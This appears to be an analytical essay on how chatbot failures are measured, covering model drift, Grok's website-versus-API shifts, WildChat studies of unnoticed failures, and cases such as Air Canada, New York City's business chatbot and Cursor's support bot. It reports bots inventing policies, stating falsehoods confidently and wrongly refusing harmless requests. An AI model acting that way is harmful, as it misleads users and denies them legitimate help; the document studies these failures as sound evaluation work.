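Even an accurate test of a chatbot can go out of date without warning. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 through the API. When asked whether a number was prime, the March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%.

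The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor soon pointed out that every number in the test was prime. When they tried composite numbers, they found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". A model that always answers "prime" scores 100% on a list of primes without checking whether any number is prime. The original result therefore showed that GPT-4's usual answer had changed, but was poor evidence that it had become worse at mathematics.

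Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers to their test. Accuracy on the revised test fell from 84% to 51%, when always giving the same answer would score about 50%. The fall was still substantial, but much smaller than the widely reported earlier one.

Those two versions had dated names, so developers could choose between them. Website users usually have no such choice. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, looked for changes on the websites themselves. They asked models to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim about genetics and migration from 0 to 100. The most striking changes were in Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI:

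| Dates | Grok version | Average rating, website | Average rating, API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October–3 November 2025 | Grok 4 | 33.2 | 24.8 |
| 8–11 November 2025 | Grok 4 | 71.0 | 24.8 |
| 23–24 November 2025 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 71.7 | 74.8 |
| 14–15 February 2026 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.5 | 75.0 |

Between the first two tests, the website's average more than doubled while the API's stayed the same. xAI did not announce a new version. Scarso and colleagues suspect a new system prompt, because Musk had shared a post about one on 7 November. The website might also have started using a different model, since Grok 4 Fast averaged 70.0 through the API two weeks later, almost exactly the website's new score.

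In February, 13 of the website's 15 answers were zero and the other two were 40 and 42. Scarso and colleagues interpret the zeros as a malfunction, because Grok gave no reasons for them, while its reasoning modes gave higher ratings with explanations. However, zero is also a defensible rating for a claim that mainstream biologists reject. Either way, the API's answers were a very poor predictor of what website users saw.

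Like Grok, Claude Opus 4.1 behaved differently on the website and through the API. In November, it refused to rate the claim in all 15 attempts on the website but rated it 25 every time through the API. Small changes in the website averages are weaker evidence, because the researchers turned randomness down in the API but could not do so on the websites.

Developers announce some chatbot updates. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported the switch to GPT-5.5 Instant on the day OpenAI announced it, and paying users could keep the previous model for three months. During that time testers could compare the two versions in the product, which they cannot do when a change is unannounced.

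### Testing the product itself

To find out whether a chatbot still has a failure, testers would have to test the chatbot itself, repeatedly and on known dates. They could put the same private questions to free and paid accounts every month, in each mode, and record the displayed model name and settings. They should also put the questions to a dated API model each time. If the website's score changed while the dated model's stayed the same, the change would have to come from the product rather than the questions or the marking.

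The questions would need to include the controls that earlier tests lacked, such as composite numbers among the primes and errands for which walking is the right choice. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90%, testers would need roughly 430 different questions on each date, or fewer if they reused the same questions.

Wang and colleagues have published software that automatically sends questions to chatbot websites. They limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours to avoid overloading the services. At that rate, asking 430 questions five times in two modes would take about 86 hours. The chatbot companies' terms of service may also forbid automated use, so independent testers might need the companies' permission.

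## Failures in real conversations and whether users notice them

Researchers chose the questions in the tests described so far, often because they expected models to get them wrong. People who use chatbots for work or errands ask different questions, and usually nobody has a list of correct answers to check the responses against. Published logs of real conversations give some idea of how often something goes wrong, but it is hard to tell from them what users noticed.

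### Failures in WildChat

WildChat is a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish the conversations anonymously. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used WildChat to estimate how many failures get no reaction from the user.

The first version of the study sampled 55% of the English conversations and removed those classified as adversarial, explicit or impossible to classify. It also excluded 28,141 conversations in which ChatGPT refused immediately, which left 168,563. Removing jailbreak attempts makes the results more relevant to ordinary use, but excluding immediate refusals also removes any harmless requests that ChatGPT wrongly refused.

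A later version covers 100,000 conversations and gives each one of four labels:

- None: the conversation succeeded.
- Visible: the user noticed a failure and reacted, for example by correcting ChatGPT, complaining or repeating the request.
- Invisible: something failed, but the user did not catch it or react.
- Mixed: the user reacted to some failures and missed others.

| | First version | Later version |
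|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 18% | 63% |
| Share of failures that were invisible | 78% | 79% |
| Share that were visible | 22% | 12% |
| Share that were mixed | not used | 9% |
| Invisible share when the user wrote more than once | 55% | 50% |

The first version treated a failure as visible if the user objected at any point, so its 22% matches the later version's visible and mixed failures combined. The overall failure rate rose from 18% to 63%, although both samples came from the same collection. The first version counted a failure only if the user's goal was not met, while the later version counted any sign of failure. Neither figure is therefore the definitive failure rate of ChatGPT in those years.

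"Invisible" is also a misleading word for some of these cases, because users can notice a failure without mentioning it. In the first version's sample, 63.5% of conversations contained only one user message. Someone who recognises a useless answer and leaves produces the same record as someone who believes it. The figures for longer conversations are more informative because those users wrote again, but they too may have noticed mistakes they didn't mention.

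In the first version, the most common pattern was what Potts and Sudhof call the drift, in which ChatGPT moves from what the user asked for to something related. The second most common was the confidence trap, in which ChatGPT states something false with certainty and the user accepts it. Each was more common than all the visible failures combined. Visible failures were unusually common in software development, where users are often experts and can run the code to see whether it works.

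These patterns overlap only partly with brittleness. A log normally contains one wording of a request, so readers cannot tell from it whether a small change would have produced a better answer. In 79% of a sample of failures, ChatGPT wrote an answer when it should have asked for a missing detail or pointed out an ambiguity. This is the closest link to the earlier tests. GPT-5 similarly acted too early on ambiguous requests in the simulated car.

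### Language models as annotators

Potts and Sudhof used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to label 168,563 conversations. They adjusted its instructions using 60 conversations that they had reviewed by hand. Each of them then read 100 more alongside the model's analysis and judged the labels to be good. This is a weak check, because a reader who sees the model's reasoning is more likely to agree with it than one who sees only the conversation.

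In the later method, several models first list signs of success or trouble in a conversation, such as a factual error or a repeated request. Another model uses that list to assign the final label. To check the last step, the researchers compared two models' labels and calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table shows how well the models agreed on whether a failure was invisible.

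| What the models read | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The list of signs | 91% | 0.83 |
| The list and the conversation | 85% | 0.70 |
| The conversation only | 75% | 0.46 |

In the last row, chance would produce about 54% agreement, and the models closed a little under half of the gap between that and full agreement. Much of the agreement in the first row came from reading the same list. The models had the most trouble with walkaways, in which the user leaves without getting what they wanted. When the models read only the conversation, they agreed on that label 49% of the time.

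Two models can also agree and both be wrong. GPT-5.4 rejected nearly all the correct answers in one part of Li and colleagues' car wash test, and a second model with the same tendency would have agreed. The models' labels still need to be compared with those of people who label the conversations without seeing any model's labels.

The choice of method mattered most when Potts and Sudhof asked whether newer models would fail in the same way. For the first version, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 whether the problem in each of about a thousand failed conversations would persist with a much more capable model, and its answer was "definitely" or "probably" for 94% of them. For the later version, they ran a set of the same prompts on newer models, and the failure rate dropped from 41.7% to under 10%. If 94% of the failures had persisted, the rate would have been about 39%.

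The direct test is much better evidence than the prediction, and it supports the view that better models are removing the failures. But Opus 4.6 graded its own answers in that test, so the true failure rate may be higher. Rerunning old prompts also doesn't show whether users would notice the remaining failures.

### Whether skilled users catch more

In a follow-up, *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), the same researchers labelled about 27,000 conversations from May 2023 to July 2025 and had Sonnet 4.5 rate how skilfully each user worked with the chatbot. Conversations with the most skilled users contained a failure 64% of the time, against 24% for the least skilled. But 59% of the most skilled users' failures were visible, compared with 12% for the least skilled users. The most skilled users also set harder tasks, averaging 3.1 on a five-point complexity scale, against 1.5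 for the least skilled.

The link between users' skill and whether they notice failures results partly from how the labels were defined. Sonnet rated users as skilled if they refined their requests and questioned the answers, and a user who does this when something goes wrong also makes the failure visible.

Skilled users also missed failures. Counting mixed cases, 41% of their failures included something they let pass. That is about 26% of all their conversations, compared with about 21% for the least skilled users. Pushing back exposes many errors, but people who attempt harder tasks have more errors to find. Similarly, in the supervision experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people accepted some wrong answers even when they were looking for them.

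Potts and Sudhof also found that 4,335 of their sampled conversations used variations of one viral prompt, which asks ChatGPT to write instructions for the image generator Midjourney. All of these conversations took place before October 2024, and they made up about a quarter of the sample from that period. ChatGPT mostly failed to do what users specified in them. The researchers left these conversations out of the figures above, but their first study covers many of the same months, so the prompt may have affected its results.

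### Air Canada's bereavement fares

Logs rarely reveal what happened after a conversation. Court rulings and official audits sometimes do, although they cover very few cases.

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died that day, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which excluded requests made after the trip. Moffatt paid full price for two flights, and Air Canada refused the refund.

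In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

The Air Canada case is poor evidence about language models, though it is famous as an AI failure. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the law firm McMillan, in *A Word of Caution*, noted that the chatbot may not have used AI at all. The conversation also took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Moffatt asked an ordinary question without trying to manipulate the system, and nothing in the ruling suggests that different wording would have helped. The correct policy was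 already on the website, so the fault was most likely in the product, which the airline allowed to contradict its own rules.

### New York City's business chatbot

Kevin Kim, New York City's commissioner for small business services, mentioned the Air Canada case during a panel discussion about the city's chatbot. "That can't happen to government," he said, according to The Markup (2024).

The city launched the chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners with rules and regulations. In 2024, reporters found that it told employers they could take a share of workers' tips and told shops they could refuse cash, both of which are illegal in the city. It also suggested that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, and it failed to give the correct minimum wage. The city then added a warning that users should "always double-check" the answers and not treat them as legal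 advice (THE CITY, 2024).

More than a year later, city auditors tested whether the problems remained. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes three kinds of inconsistency. The chatbot said it had no information when the auditors asked about putting out a restaurant's trash, but gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. It did not help with "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but did once they changed the last words to "5 year old kid". Its answers also changed when they typed "nyc" instead of "NYC".

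The last two look like brittleness in a deployed product, and the auditors worried that it would affect people who speak English as a second language. But answers to the trash question varied even when the wording stayed the same. The report does not describe repeated trials of each wording, and without them chance could explain all three.

Another failure seems to have come from a badly set topic filter. When users asked about trash collection, business licences and cash assistance, the chatbot replied that it only covered city government, although all three are city matters. The Markup had reported that the city seemed to restrict the chatbot's subjects after the first complaints. The wrong answers about tips and cash could have come from missing documents or from a model that misread the right ones, but the published reports do not establish which. Some readers later sent the chatbot absurd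 questions on purpose, but ordinary questions had produced the errors about tips and vouchers.

In January 2026 New York City's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the city's chatbot "functionally unusable" and named cutting it as a possible way to save money in a budget with a $12 billion gap. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

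### A policy that did not exist

In April 2025 a support bot for Cursor, a programming tool, told a developer that each subscription now covered only one device. The company had no such policy, and the claim spread on Reddit and Hacker News before the company corrected it. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) quotes co-founder Michael Truell calling the claim "an incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot".

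In this case, the bot more clearly lacked information. It had no policy to report and made one up, which is closer to ChatGPT's invented citations than to a failure caused by wording. The company also chose to let the bot answer customers without a person checking its claims about policy. There is no sign that the developer provoked the answer.

### Why incidents do not give a failure rate

These cases show that chatbots can cause real losses and confusion, but a thousand more of them would not show how often chatbots fail. The number of incidents that become public is roughly

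R = N × p × d

where N is the number of conversations, p is the share with a serious error, and d is the chance that someone notices such an error and publicises it. Outsiders usually see only R. Ten reports could come from a million conversations with an error rate of 0.1% if one error in a hundred becomes public. They could equally come from an error rate of 1% if one in a thousand does.

Some kinds of error are also more likely to be publicized than others. Information Age's *AI advice leaves worker $1,230 poorer* (2026) reports an Australian employment case in which a worker lost money on a hopeless claim because of faulty AI guidance. Someone who got equally bad advice and dropped the claim would have left no public record. An amusing mistake about spelling can reach millions of people without costing anyone money.

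Feedback on New York's chatbot produced two very different estimates of dissatisfaction. In July and August 2025, users asked it more than 2,200 questions and left 70 ratings, 50 of them negative. The auditors reported that 71% of those who responded were dissatisfied. The city put negative feedback at around 2.25% of all responses, which is a fair estimate of dissatisfaction only if everyone who left no rating was satisfied. If they were all dissatisfied, and each rating concerned one question, the figure would be 99%.

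The city also claimed that over 95% of answers were accurate. It had divided by the number of recorded answers. When the auditors divided by the number of questions asked instead, the August figures ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%.

Even a very low error rate produces many failures across millions of conversations. Suppose a chatbot makes a serious error in 0.1% of its one million daily conversations. That is 1,000 errors a day, or 365,000 a year. If 78% of them passed without a reaction, as in the first WildChat study, 220 users a day would object. If one in a hundred of those users posted a screenshot, about 800 would appear each year. A person who had one conversation a day would have about a 31% chance of encountering at least one serious error in a year.

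An average error rate can also hide who is affected. If all the errors concern one subject that comes up once in a thousand conversations, such as housing vouchers, everyone who asks about it gets bad advice, even if they ask again.

Growth in use makes incident trends even harder to interpret. Potts and Sudhof cite an estimate that ChatGPT handled 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2.6 billion a year later. If the error rate per message had halved in that time, the number of errors would still have nearly tripled.

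### Errors that users can tolerate

In the first WildChat study, Sonnet rated 84% of the conversations as good or acceptable, although "acceptable" could include a 100-word summary when the user had asked for 50 words. Many people would shorten such a summary themselves and still save time.

Potts and Sudhof also cite workplace studies by Brynjolfsson and colleagues and by Cui and colleagues in which AI raised productivity and helped people with less experience in their field the most. The study by Cui and colleagues was based on three field experiments with software developers. Results like these already include the time workers lose to mistakes they catch, but they may miss the harm from mistakes that nobody discovers until later.

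Whether an occasional error is tolerable depends on how much harm it does. Suppose a chatbot saves ten minutes on each task but makes an undetected error in one task out of fifty. If an error takes two hours to fix, the user loses an average of 2.4 minutes per task to errors and still saves 7.6 minutes. If it takes ten hours, the average loss is 12 minutes and the user would be better off without the chatbot. A quick check that catches most errors could make the chatbot worthwhile again, which is one reason programmers can use models that still make mistakes.

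Growing use is weaker evidence of benefit, because people may keep using a chatbot either because it helps them or because they haven't noticed its errors. The setting can also affect how much users rely on a chatbot. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* contrasts a public chatbot that looks up office hours with one inside a customer's account that addresses the customer by name. Users have more reason to rely on the second, and a company that builds it can expect its errors to do more damage.

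### Auditing samples of real conversations

Auditing a random sample of conversations with each new model version would settle much of this. The companies hold the logs, so they would need to give an independent auditor access under privacy rules. People who know the subject should grade the answers without knowing which version produced them.

Measuring rare errors requires large samples. Auditors would need about 43,000 conversations to estimate an error rate of 0.1% to within 0.03 percentage points, and only about 43 of those conversations would contain an error. They would need about 1,800 conversations to estimate a rate of 5% to within one percentage point.

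A language model could screen the larger sample, but its false alarms would outnumber the real errors. If 1,000 of a million conversations contained errors, a model that caught them all but wrongly flagged 2% of the good conversations would raise nearly 20,000 false alarms. People would have to check the flagged conversations, as well as a random selection of the others to find out what the model had missed.

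Auditors would need to compare versions in two ways. Taking a new random sample of conversations for each version would show what users experience, but people may attempt harder tasks as models improve. Giving every version the same old requests would hold the tasks constant, but only the first replies would be comparable, because the user's next message depends on the first reply. To learn whether users notice errors, auditors could ask some of them a few days later whether they relied on the answer and whether it turned out to be right.

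For each confirmed error, researchers should repeat the original request several times and then try several rewordings, to tell whether the error came from sensitivity to wording, missing knowledge or chance.
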